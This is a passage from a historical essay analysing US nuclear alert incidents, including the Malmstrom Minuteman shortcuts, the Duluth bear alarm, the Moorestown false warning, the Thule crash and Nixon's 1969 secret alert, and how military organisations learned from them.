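A more serious dispute arose over how to fly nuclear weapons between bases. The dispersed fighters needed extra weapons, and some weapons had to return to their home bases for maintenance. The Continental Air Defense Command ordered pilots on these ferry flights to keep a safety pin in the MB-1's igniter. It also ordered crews to remove the cartridges that ejected the weapon. This prevented pilots from dropping it in an emergency, which the Air Force's rules allowed if landing with it seemed more dangerous.

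A squadron commander in Washington state objected and thought cargo aircraft should carry the weapons instead, but that would have meant taking the weapons apart, packing them and waiting three to five days for a flight. The California division told its units to stop ferrying nuclear weapons until it had an answer. Air Defense Command replied that the Joint Chiefs had approved the order, so the order stood.

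Without the cartridges, a pilot could not release a nuclear weapon over a town by mistake. But if his engine failed, he had to land with the weapon and risk a fire, or bail out and let it crash with the aircraft. The Joint Chiefs accepted this danger to prevent accidental releases. Their choice was defensible, and it restored the safety pins that had been missing on 22 October, but the commands were still arguing about it at the end of the year.

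### The fighters sent from Alaska

On the night of 26 October a US U-2 spy plane flying over the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. The northern lights had made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down, and he ran out of fuel while still over Siberia. US commanders in Alaska sent F-102s to escort him as he glided home and to keep the Soviet fighters out of US airspace. Phillips, who relies on Sagan where accounts differ, writes in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that the F-102s carried nuclear missiles and that any of their pilots could have fired them at his own discretion.

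Under NORAD's peacetime readiness rules, fighters on standby to identify unknown aircraft carried conventional weapons. Flights with the nuclear GAR-11 missile were allowed at DEFCON 3, which had been in force for four days. If the F-102s carried that missile, as seems likely, nobody broke the Air Force's rule. The Joint Chiefs had in effect approved such flights when they ordered the alert, and Phillips mentions no separate decision to send nuclear weapons on this mission. The exception was meant for fighters meeting Soviet bombers, but here it covered a rescue near the Soviet coast.

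Phillips's phrase "at his own discretion" probably describes what the pilot could physically do, not what his orders allowed. A frightened pilot could have fired despite his orders. In the northeastern United States, the regional commander kept for himself the power to order the use of nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft. The Alaskan pilots presumably had similar orders, although Eisenhower had also given air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers.

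The U-2 got home, and nobody fired. For the incident to become a catastrophe, the Soviet fighters would have had to follow the U-2 far enough to meet the F-102s, and an American pilot would have had to fire a nuclear missile, either by mistake or because he believed he was under attack. Soviet commanders would then have had to judge whether a nuclear explosion near their coast was one pilot's act or the start of a war.

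### The first Minuteman missiles

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was preparing the Air Force's first Minuteman missiles when the Cuban Missile Crisis began. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews could launch it much faster than the Atlas or Titan. The missile wing's official historian, Hallsell (2022), says in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that the wing accepted its first group of missiles before Boeing technicians had finished testing them. General Power ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. His airmen had to "kluge the system", or make it work with improvised fixes.

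Under peacetime rules, only the president could authorise a Minuteman launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. To help enforce this, the Air Force normally stored the equipment and codes that enabled a launch away from the missile. Phillips writes that when the first missile was ready, no armed guards were available to escort these items from storage, so the wing put them all at the missile site. One person could then have launched a fully armed missile at a target in the US war plan.

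A second control was probably missing too. In the finished Minuteman system, a prompt launch needed crews in two launch centres to turn their keys. Only the first group of missiles was complete in October 1962, and each group had one launch centre, so there may have been no second crew to take part. Phillips says the wing put the codes in the "silo", but Minuteman crews worked in a launch centre some distance from their missiles. If the codes were in the launch centre, the claim that one crew could have launched would make more sense.

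An early newspaper report of Sagan's findings, Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, makes the episode look more deliberate. It quotes Sagan as saying that officers at Malmstrom had "jerry-rigged" their missiles so that they could launch them independently. Sagan also said that when investigators examined this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.

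These accounts agree that the wing took shortcuts to get the missiles ready, but differ on the details. Phillips says the first missile was ready on 26 October, while Hallsell says it went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. Both could be right if the wing needed another day to put a finished missile on alert. Hallsell does not mention the codes or the altered evidence. He treats the episode as a success and quotes Andrus's belief that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". It is harder to tell whether the officers wanted the power to launch on their own or acquired it because they were short of guards. If the report of altered evidence is right, at least some of them knew that their superiors would object.

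Power approved the rush, but none of these accounts shows that he or anyone in Washington approved the arrangement with the codes. Malmstrom is therefore the clearest case of improvisation, and also a case of a weapon that entered service too early.

An unauthorised launch would still have required a crew to act without an order or believe a false one. The missile would also have had to work, and nobody was sure that it would. The wing repeatedly took its missiles off alert to correct faults and then put them back on, so the haste that removed the safeguards may also have made a launch less likely to succeed. Neither Phillips nor Hallsell says when the wing moved the codes back into separate storage. Finishing the system provided the lasting remedy, because once other launch centres came into service, a prompt launch needed a second crew to agree.

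### Coded locks and safer warheads

A coded lock stops a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally hold. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, now known as permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons in European NATO countries. The Air Force later added coded controls to its long-range missiles and bombers.

These controls would have closed the pathway at Malmstrom. If the crew had needed a code from a distant headquarters, it would have mattered much less where the wing kept the rest of the equipment. Phillips retells a story from 1971 about a missile crew who recorded a launch message and played it to the next crew on duty as a joke. The new crew were alarmed, but under normal conditions they could not have launched without outside confirmation. The same joke might have been far more dangerous at Malmstrom in October 1962.

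A coded lock prevents unauthorized use only while the weapon's crew does not have the code. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that for years SAC had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Leaders might also release real codes early in a crisis, for the same reason that Eisenhower delegated authority, which would leave the weapons without this protection at the height of an alert.

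Locks also do little to reduce the danger from crashes and fires. The National Security Archive says that the B-52s that crashed in North Carolina, Spain and Greenland in the 1960s carried weapons with a core of nuclear material inside a shell of high explosive. If the explosive went off, it could scatter plutonium. Phillips writes that at the time of the Greenland crash in 1968, nobody could guarantee that the weapons were "one-point safe", which means that there would be no nuclear explosion if the high explosive went off at a single point.

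From the late 1970s, weapon designers added two devices that work together. A strong link blocks electricity from reaching the detonators until it receives a particular signal. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, and in a fire it fails before the strong link does. The designers also began to use explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

These changes make a weapon safer in a runway accident like the one at Hulman or a fuel fire like the one that nearly started at Williams. Because they barely reduce readiness, a commander has little reason to waive them during an alert. But they do not stop a pilot who fires on purpose or a crew that believes a false order, because in both cases the weapon receives all the proper signals.

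Coded locks also suited the fighters poorly, because a pilot might have only a few minutes to catch a bomber and no radio contact with anyone who had the code. The United States eventually removed that danger by retiring its nuclear air-defence weapons, the last of them in 1986, according to the National Security Archive.

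## Small faults that combine only during an alert

The waivers and shortcuts of October 1962 removed barriers to accidents, but each could do harm only in combination with another failure, which could be quite small. A badly wired alarm or an old launch schedule would have meant an hour's work for somebody on an ordinary day, but it could be dangerous during the alert because weapons, crews and expectations were in place that normally were not.

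### The intruder at Duluth

Late in the evening of 25 October, a guard at the Duluth Sector Direction Center in Minnesota, which controlled interceptors over part of the Midwest, saw a large animal, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He mistook it for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. US planners expected saboteurs to strike before a Soviet attack, and McMullen and colleagues write that dozens of armed squads turned out.

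According to Phillips, someone had wired the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly. Instead of the sabotage alarm, the crews heard the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed F-106 interceptors to take off. Sagan told Racket, a Minnesota news site, that this klaxon signaled a Soviet attack. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during DEFCON 3, so they believed a war had started.

Staff in the region had sensibly cancelled all exercises because somebody might mistake a simulated attack for a real one, which McMullen and colleagues call "too horrible to contemplate". In August inspectors had tested how fast the fighters at Duluth could take off, and the pilots took 19 minutes just to get into their seats. A pilot who heard a klaxon that month could suppose it was another test, but in October, with exercises cancelled, he could not. The cancellation made it less likely that somebody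 would mistake a drill for an attack, but it made any other false alarm more convincing.

The fighters were at Volk only because of the dispersal. Volk, an Air National Guard field, was fully operational only in summer. Most dispersal bases had a single ordinary line to the centre that controlled them. These lines mattered a great deal during an alarm, and some lines in the region failed. On the same day as the Duluth alarm, a radar station lost contact with its headquarters. Its commander got through on a commercial line and arranged for a transport aircraft to circle overhead and relay his radio messages, but technicians restored the telephones before the aircraft was needed.

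Volk contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake. An officer then drove a car towards the aircraft and signalled them to stop. Phillips writes that the aircraft were already starting down the runway, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* mentions only that the pilots had boarded and a commander drove out to block the way.

If the fighters had taken off, controllers could still have tried to recall them by radio. If that had failed, the pilots would have been looking for Soviet bombers while American bombers were also in the air. The air defence region had incomplete information about SAC's wartime bomber routes because the commands were halfway through changing how they shared it. Staff did not finish collecting the missing routes until early November. Two days before the alarm, eight B-47s had landed at Duluth, completely surprising the people who ran the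 airfield. The most likely victim of a mistaken attack was therefore an American bomber. The F-106 had a crew of one, and Sagan told Racket that only the pilot's "determination and training" prevented use of the weapon.

McMullen and colleagues instead report that the klaxon went off at Duluth itself, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and sent out its alert aircraft as a precaution. Someone recalled them before takeoff, and the Air Force later changed the klaxon system at Duluth to prevent a repeat. The two accounts may describe the same event, because the squadron had fighters at both places that night. The repair at Duluth is hard to explain if the faulty wiring was at Volk. The squadron's crews at Volk were also on one hour's notice, so a rush to the runway there is a little surprising. But the official history gives the incident only a few lines,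 and the story of the car on the runway is too specific to dismiss. The location matters for deciding whether the alert created this danger.

### A test launch among armed missiles

A few hours later, at four in the morning on 26 October, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an intercontinental missile in a test that the Air Force had scheduled before the crisis. Sagan identifies the missile as an Atlas in an account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), while Phillips calls it a Titan. When the alert began, technicians fitted nuclear warheads to the nine missiles around it but left the test nose cone on this one. The crew then launched it on schedule, without further orders from political leaders in Washington and without their knowledge.

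The missile at Vandenberg worked, and the crew had permission to fire it. But no one had reconsidered the test schedule, which became dangerous when the alert made the test range part of the nuclear force. An observer who knew that some missiles there carried warheads, but not that a test was scheduled, would have had reason to think that an armed missile had just been launched.

Officials had considered a very similar danger. The Pentagon postponed every launch that would pass over Cuba, including a Thor rocket due to fly on 24 October. It had learned of this risk in November 1960, when parts of a Thor fell on the island and reportedly killed a cow. But missiles from Vandenberg flew over the Pacific, so the order did not apply to them. Perrow's theory predicts gaps of this kind.

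No one stopped this sequence, and whether it came close to disaster depends on what Soviet officers could see. They most likely could not have detected the launch in time to react to it. Michael Krepon points out in his Arms Control Wonk article that the Soviet Union had no warning satellite in orbit in 1962. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, it had no warning system good enough to put its missiles on alert until the early 1970s. It is therefore doubtful that Soviet officers were watching US missiles as closely as Americans were watching theirs, or that they would have known about the warheads, as Phillips assumes. They might have heard about the launch afterwards, when the lack of any explosion would have reassured them.

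### The radar at Moorestown

American missile-warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, and could not detect a missile coming from Cuba. The Air Force therefore turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards the island and had it working as a warning post by 24 October. Two other radars, at Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, were supposed to confirm its detections. The operators at Moorestown expected five minutes or less between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States, which was even less warning than most SAC bases would get.

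*Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long passages from Sagan's study of this system. On the afternoon of 26 October, the Air Force fired a Titan II from Florida on a routine test. Nobody had told the radar operators at Moorestown, who suddenly saw a missile on their screens and took a few tense minutes to see that it was heading southeast, away from the country. The Air Defense Command quickly sent a colonel to Florida to explain the problem, and from then on the test range gave the radar sites advance notice of launches. Sagan counted this in favour of high-reliability theory, because the operators had told a friendly missile from a hostile one with a single radar and the organisation had corrected its procedures within a day.

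The correction covered missile tests, but a false alarm two days later had a different cause. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would hit a point 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command.

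Several checks that would have exposed the error were missing. Moorestown normally received notice of passing satellites, but the office that supplied it had other work during the crisis. Laredo did not begin operating until later that day. Technicians had only started to modify the Thomasville radar on 27 October, and its missile-warning crew took over on the 30th. NORAD therefore had no second radar to check the warning against. It learned that the warning was false when no explosion occurred at 9:02, and staff at Moorestown then explained what had happened.

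The test tape is surprising because air defence staff elsewhere had stopped exercises for fear of exactly this confusion, although operators who have just converted a radar to an unfamiliar job do need a way to check that it works. At Laredo, the lack of a quick, accurate test was one of the main problems. In the upper Midwest, staff resumed simulated training in mid-November after working out how to keep it separate from the real picture. They found they could restore the real picture in under 15 minutes, which would have been far too slow for a missile from Cuba.

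The second radar, at Laredo, was there to catch Moorestown's errors, but it produced a false warning of its own at 5:26 that afternoon, just after starting work on its first day. Its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD could not tell which station had sent the message. It assumed the sender was Moorestown, which it trusted more, and so gave the warning more weight. Moorestown did not contradict the message. By the time the report reached NORAD's commander, nothing had exploded, and officers gave it little credence.

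These incidents do not appear in the official reports written after the crisis. Sagan reconstructed the false warnings from log books, unit histories and interviews with participants. These sources are reasonable evidence that the warnings happened, but weaker evidence of how close anyone came to acting on them. Phillips writes only that the error was discovered before anyone had done anything irrevocable.

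### The klaxon at Kincheloe

On 25 October 1973, while US forces were at DEFCON 3, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer recognised that the alarm was false and called the crews back before any bomber took off.

This account comes from Phillips, who drew mostly on Sagan, and it is difficult to check. In 2009 the Air Force released a history of the 1973 alert, but the National Security Archive complained that the redactions hid even the order to go to DEFCON 3. It is unclear how many crews responded or whether they thought they were going to war. Crews also ran to their bombers during drills, so the account could be true whatever they believed.

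The alert did make a false alarm more dangerous. Crews at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam loaded B-52s with nuclear weapons, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so a false klaxon there could have sent more armed bombers into motion than a week earlier. Positive control would still have applied to any that took off. The duty officer also recognised the problem quickly, and Kincheloe looks like a case in which an organisation's ordinary checks worked.

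### The bomber that watched the radar

The crash near Thule, Greenland, on 21 January 1968 happened outside a crisis, but it shows how a backup can make an accident possible. This is relevant to alerts because much of what a military does during one is add backups.

Thule had one of the large radars that watched for Soviet missiles. Its loss would have been an early sign of war, so US commanders wanted to be sure they would know if someone destroyed it. They had three sources of information. The first was the direct link between the radar station and NORAD. The second was a "bomb alarm", a sensor that could report the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast destroyed the sensor. Its display at headquarters showed green when all was well, yellow when the sensor or its line had failed, and red for a nuclear explosion. The third was a B-52 on airborne alert that stayed near Thule and could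 relay messages by radio.

The bomber had already proved useful on 24 November 1961, when all communication between SAC and NORAD failed, cutting SAC off from its three warning radars. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC could not tell the failure from an attack. Crews at its bases started their engines, and Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reported that bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs rushed to the runways. A B-52 near Thule, which did not depend on the relay station, then reached the radar station by radio and confirmed that nothing had happened.

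In 1968 a fire broke out aboard the B-52 on this duty. The pilot tried to reach the base for an emergency landing, but the fire spread too fast and the crew bailed out without contacting SAC headquarters. The empty bomber flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles away. The high explosive in its four nuclear weapons went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

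The weapons were not certain to be one-point safe. If one had caused a nuclear explosion close enough to the base, the direct link would have gone dead, the bomber would have stopped answering and the bomb alarm would have turned red. All three signs would have been consistent with a Soviet attack on the radar. The alarm would have correctly detected a nuclear explosion, but it could not have shown whose weapon it was. White House officials were unlikely to think of an American bomber, because the map of flight routes the president had approved showed none near Thule.

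Sagan devoted a whole chapter to this accident, under the heading of redundancy and reliability. His argument is easier to follow with invented numbers. If each of two links to Thule is out of order for one hour in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will be out together for one hour in a million. A third, similar independent link reduces that to one hour in a billion. But if the third link is a bomber, and in two hours out of a million it has an accident that destroys all three links, the chance of losing everything is about two in a million, twice what it was without the bomber.

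In general, if the links fail with probabilities a, b and c, and the third link brings with it a probability k of an accident that disables all of them, the chance of total silence changes roughly from

ab to abc + k

The backup reduces the total risk only if k is smaller than ab(1 − c), the risk it removes. When the first two links are more reliable, the backup removes less risk, so a smaller chance of the shared accident is enough to cancel the benefit.

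This does not prove that the bomber at Thule was a mistake. The first two links were never as independent as the simple calculation assumes. The 1961 failure had a common cause in the land lines, and the bomber protected against failures of that kind. By this measure, the bomber would have done net harm only if crashes that destroyed the base were more frequent than such failures, which seems unlikely. The crash was so troubling because the resulting signals would have been so convincing. There are very few innocent explanations for a dead line, a missing bomber and a red light together, though there are many for a dead line alone.

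Even then, officers would have had some reason for doubt. A missile attack from the Soviet Union should have appeared on Thule's radar some minutes before the explosion, and they would have received no such report. They also knew that bomb alarms could be wrong. During the November 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, faulty circuits turned two alarms in different cities red. A government emergency command centre went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

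There is little reason to rely on the story that the 1968 crash actually sent a false signal of a nuclear explosion. Wentworth heard it from a late friend who had worked in Thule's cable building and believed the bomber had struck the alarm's cable. The account is second-hand, the friend said he had erased his recordings, and the claim is hard to reconcile with a crash seven miles out on the ice.

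The United States stopped flying armed bombers on continuous airborne alert later in 1968. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the crash finally prompted this decision after several earlier accidents. SAC then kept its alert bombers on the ground, where they could not monitor Thule but also posed no risk of crashing into it.

During an alert, people quickly add many backups at once. Extra bombers in the air back up those on the ground, dispersal fields back up the main bases, and in 1962 new radars backed up one another. A failure in any of these backups can affect what it was meant to protect, as the false warning from Laredo affected NORAD's assessment of the situation. In peacetime, engineers have time to look for such failures before a backup enters service.

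### Telling new pathways from old faults

Whether a sequence of events could have happened without an alert depends on how much detail the description includes. Every accident is new if the description gives the exact time and the names of the crew, and none is if it says only "a false alarm". A workable test is to describe each step by the equipment, the weapons and the duties of the people involved, then remove whatever the alert had added, restore the normal practice of the same year, and see whether the sequence could still happen.

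If a step would be impossible without the alert, the alert opened a new pathway, one of the qⱼ in the earlier notation. If every step would still be possible, the alert at most made an old fault more likely or more harmful, which raises one of the pᵢ′. A change in what people expect belongs in the second group, because a false alarm can mislead calm crews too, although frightened ones are easier to mislead.

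| Case | What the alert had added | Could the same steps occur on an ordinary day? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaxon at Volk Field, 1962 | Nuclear-armed fighters at a field that normally had none | No | New pathway |
| Klaxon at Duluth, if the official history is right | A ban on drills, which made the alarm more believable | Yes | Old fault made worse |
| Vandenberg launch, 1962 | Warheads on the surrounding missiles | The launch could, but not among newly armed missiles | New pathway, probably almost closed |
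| Moorestown warning, 1962 | A hastily converted warning post without its backups | No | New pathway |
| Kincheloe klaxon, 1973 | More armed bombers and more anxious crews | Yes | Old fault made worse |
| Thule crash, 1968 | Nothing, as there was no raised alert | Yes, and it did | Danger of routine airborne alert |

The Kincheloe case is straightforward because SAC kept armed bombers on ground alert every day, and a klaxon could fail at any time. In 1961, an overheated motor had sent crews to their bombers when there was no worldwide alert. The Berlin crisis was then at its height, but the aircraft, crews and alarms were all part of the normal routine.

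The bomber that crashed at Thule was on a routine mission, so the crash did not require a raised alert. An alert like the one in 1962 would only have made such a crash more likely, by multiplying the number of airborne missions.

Vandenberg meets the criterion only technically. The alert undoubtedly created a new situation by placing armed missiles around a test launch. But for the launch to lead to nuclear war, a Soviet officer would have had to see it and misread it within minutes, and in 1962 there was probably no officer in a position to do so. The same combination would have been much more dangerous ten or fifteen years later, once the Soviet Union had a working warning system.

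Whether the intruder alarm shows that alerts create new ways for accidents to happen depends on which account is right. Sagan's version, which places the incident at Volk, supports that claim, because without the alert Volk would have had no nuclear-armed fighters to send. The official history, in which the 11th Squadron misunderstood a klaxon at Duluth, supports only the weaker claim that an alert makes existing faults more dangerous. Some fighters at their home bases already stood on daily alert with nuclear weapons loaded, so the squadron could have made the same mistake in the summer, although its pilots would have been more inclined to suspect a test.

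Test data have also caused a false warning in peacetime, which weakens the case for calling Moorestown a new kind of accident. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and three other command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, software simulating an attack had passed from a test into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that no one could establish exactly how.

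But at Moorestown that fault was only one step toward the false warning. In peacetime, the radar did not watch for missiles from Cuba, its operators had no telephone line for warning of an impact in Florida within minutes, and they received notice of passing satellites. Without the alert, the confusion over a test tape would not have spread beyond New Jersey. In 1979, NORAD could also check satellites and other radars that were working normally, and it dismissed the warning within six minutes. By then some aircraft had taken off, including the president's airborne command post, without the president. The 1962 warning allowed less than six minutes, and the two radars that could have contradicted it were not yet in service.

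## How orders change on the way down and why lessons are lost

Leaders who order an alert choose a level or a handful of measures. Military commands turn that order into thousands of actions, mostly by drawing on plans that officers wrote earlier and that the leaders may never have read. Each headquarters decides what the order means for its own units. No political leader in Washington knew about the missile launch at Vandenberg in October 1962, and the map of bomber routes that the president had approved did not show the flights near Thule.

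Commanders can even start an alert that their leaders have decided against. Early in the Cuban crisis, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, agreed not to put NATO on alert, so as not to provoke the Soviet Union. When the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3, they gave Norstad discretion, and he did not order a NATO alert. According to Phillips, several of his subordinates nevertheless raised bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain to DEFCON 3 or close to it. General Truman Landon, who commanded US air forces in Europe, seems to have been the main cause. He had begun alert procedures on his own initiative on 17 October, five days before Kennedy's speech. The head of Britain's Bomber Command, Air Marshal Cross, prolonged an unrelated exercise and later brought his nuclear forces to 15 minutes' readiness. Neither Macmillan nor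 the defence minister had authorised this.

Both men could argue that they were protecting forces the Soviet Union would attack first. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) treats such organisational malfunctions as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war, because people at many levels of the American and Soviet militaries could act on their own.

### The secret alert of October 1969

The alert of October 1969 is easier to trace from the top down because many of the orders are now public. That autumn President Nixon put aside a plan to bomb and mine North Vietnam, partly because of antiwar protests, and ordered a secret alert instead. On 9 October the White House asked the Pentagon for actions to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". Nixon had given North Vietnam until that date to make progress in the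 peace talks, according to the National Security Archive.

Historians still dispute Nixon's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians, with full access to the classified record, found no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, but the Vietnam explanation has better direct support. On 17 October his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had told him about "signal-type activity" meant to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam.

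The commanders learned much less. *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (Department of Defense, 1969) told them that "higher authority" wanted to test US forces' response to a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. The commanders' actions were to be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. SAC was to stop all training flights on 13 October and put as many bombers as possible back on ground alert. Other commands followed two days later, with orders to reach the highest readiness they could without changing the DEFCON. That limit probably kept peacetime safety rules in force, but each commander had to decide how far to go.

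General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also gave the commanders about two days to suggest further measures. They had to choose signals without knowing what the signals were for. Admiral John McCain, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, considered more reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union but advised against them, partly because of the risk to the aircraft. According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), Pentagon planners rejected such flights for a similar reason.

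The White House proposed shadowing Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam, but Wheeler dropped the idea to save money. Kissinger and his assistant Alexander Haig insisted on it, and on 20 October the destroyer Orleck intercepted and followed a Soviet ship.

SAC went further than the first plan for a visible signal, which included grounding training flights and putting more bombers on ground alert, but no armed flights. SAC already had a scheme for airborne alert in a crisis, and its commander, General Bruce Holloway, was among those who sent in suggestions. In *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests*, Wheeler (1969) sent the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, a package that included airborne alert by B-52s with nuclear weapons, which would bring back one of the most dangerous practices of the early 1960s. The White House approved every item on 17 October, so SAC did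 not disobey anyone.

Suri writes in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that 18 armed B-52s took off on 27 October and flew for 18 hours, racing towards the Soviet border. According to Burr and Kimball's summary, SAC's order was less aggressive and had the bombers circle over eastern Alaska. Even there, a fire on board could have led to another crash like the one at Thule 21 months earlier. SAC also loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers that stood on the ground without crews.

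The alert also overlapped with HIGH HEELS, a worldwide exercise the Pentagon had scheduled for 15 to 23 October, in which commanders would practise sending orders for nuclear war. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the Soviets might pick up a threatening exercise message while watching real US forces go quiet and stop flying. The exercise traffic could also delay urgent reports about how the Soviets were reacting. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

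In this case the Pentagon found a dangerous combination before it could do harm, which counts in favour of high-reliability theory. It was less thorough about the rest of the alert. The State Department's *Editorial Note* prints a list of questions for Laird's meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 20 October, including what risks the remaining tests carried and whether they were manageable. By then the alert was a week old, and the White House had already approved the armed flights.

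Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. The evidence that it was ineffective is strong. On 27 October the CIA saw no sign of acute Soviet concern, and Kissinger had put the chance of success at 30 percent in one telephone call and 10 percent in another 80 minutes later. The danger is harder to establish, because none of these accounts records an accident or a close call. Kissinger told Suri that the operation was designed to be safe, but the design was meant to avoid alarming the Soviets, which does not prevent accidents such as a fire in a bomber.

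*The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes the alert as "loosely coupled to the president's orders", because officers resisted, ignored or only partly carried out some orders, and acted more vigorously where that suited their commands. This looseness can exist alongside the tight coupling that Perrow described. Bombers, tankers and warning systems may leave no time to correct a mistake, even while the forces do only roughly what the leader intended. The looseness is not always harmful, since McCain's advice and Laird's objection both made the alert safer.

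### The route over the Arctic

On 23 August 1962, the crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 got lost over the Arctic Ocean. The bomber was on airborne alert, which SAC flew along two main routes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* describes one across the Atlantic to the Mediterranean and another around Canada, with a refuelling near Alaska. On the route around Canada, bombers flew southwest from the tip of Ellesmere Island to Barter Island on the Alaskan coast. The crew steered 20 degrees too far north, which took them about a third of a mile off route for every mile they flew. They came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island, where the Americans believed the Soviets based fighters with a range of 400 miles.

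Crews had few ways to check their position so far north, and the error could easily happen again, so SAC decided to use a less provocative route. But Phillips writes that the orders had still not gone out when the Cuban crisis began two months later, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis. All the steps in this failure could have happened on an ordinary day, but the crisis made it more dangerous. SAC was by then flying several times as many airborne alert missions as before. Although only some went north, the error had more chances to recur, and Soviet officers had more reason to mistake a lost bomber for an attacker.

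Phillips mentions no bomber that repeated the mistake during the crisis, but a U-2 pilot made a similar one. After a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace in August, commanders ordered pilots to stay at least 100 miles away from Soviet airspace, but the order gave them no better way to find their position. On 26 October, a pilot ended up over Siberia while flying a new route across the North Pole, where he could check his position only by sextant.

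### Why the hazards survive

The delay in changing the bomber route may have been ordinary slowness, since a new route also required new meeting points for tankers. Sagan thought military organisations also had deeper reasons for learning badly from their mistakes.

People who report an error may be punished for it. Phillips believes many American false alarms remain unknown because officers wanted to avoid blame and protect their units' reputations. The report of altered evidence at Malmstrom, if true, is the clearest example. Even a correct decision can end a career. In September 1983 a Soviet officer judged that a warning of attack was false and did not pass it on. Phillips writes that the officer was right, but that his superiors disgraced him for disobeying orders.

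Even when people report errors, secrecy keeps the reports from those who could learn from them. According to a document obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, and 32 of those incidents were serious accidents (Blair 2014). The Pentagon classified one of Blair's studies of command and control so highly that the National Security Archive (2019) could not find a copy. Burr and Kimball waited eight years for Wheeler's file on the 1969 alert, though administrative problems caused part of the delay. When the State Department published the list of further measures for that alert, it left out that the B-52s would carry nuclear weapons.

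Secrecy also stopped the participants from learning. A week after the alert ended, Wheeler told Laird that its success was difficult to judge because "the objectives of the test are unknown". He suggested that next time at least the two of them and the senior commanders should know the aim.

Sagan's point about rival interests is harder to prove. In the 1969 alert, commanders interpreted orders to suit their own organisations, and it is reasonable to suspect that they interpreted accidents the same way. The missile wing at Malmstrom remembers its improvised launch system as a triumph, and its official history leaves out the codes. But one unit's flattering history is only weak evidence that the Air Force as a whole drew the wrong lesson.

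Even people who have nothing to hide can underestimate the danger of a crisis because it ended well. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war, but in 1988 he wrote that the risk in the Cuban crisis had been "small, given the prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". Phillips objects that commanders in Europe had raised their alert levels without those leaders' approval. Bundy may have been right about the risk from deliberate decisions, but Kennedy's prudence could not have stopped a bomber from straying off course.

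A Hudson Institute paper discusses what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls". People can take a caught false alarm as evidence that the checks work or that they nearly failed. The best way to decide is to ask what stopped the sequence. At Kincheloe in 1973, a duty officer did his job, which is some reason for confidence. The Moorestown false alarm gives no such reason, because NORAD learned the truth when the predicted explosion did not happen.

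### What the military did learn

The US Air Force ran a formal programme to prevent nuclear accidents and published a periodical about it. *Nuclear Safety* (1966) urged supervisors to let only qualified and reliable people handle weapons. Such advice can reduce mistakes at a single base, but it does little when two commands' plans conflict.

The best example of learning is the end of routine airborne alert. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped the flights the day after the Thule crash. This removed a large risk, because SAC had kept armed bombers in the air for most of the 1960s. But the change came only after several crashes, and it applied only to routine operations. SAC kept the option of armed flights for a crisis and used it less than two years later, in October 1969, to send a signal when there was no crisis. Those flights lasted about four days,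 compared with years of routine flights before Thule.

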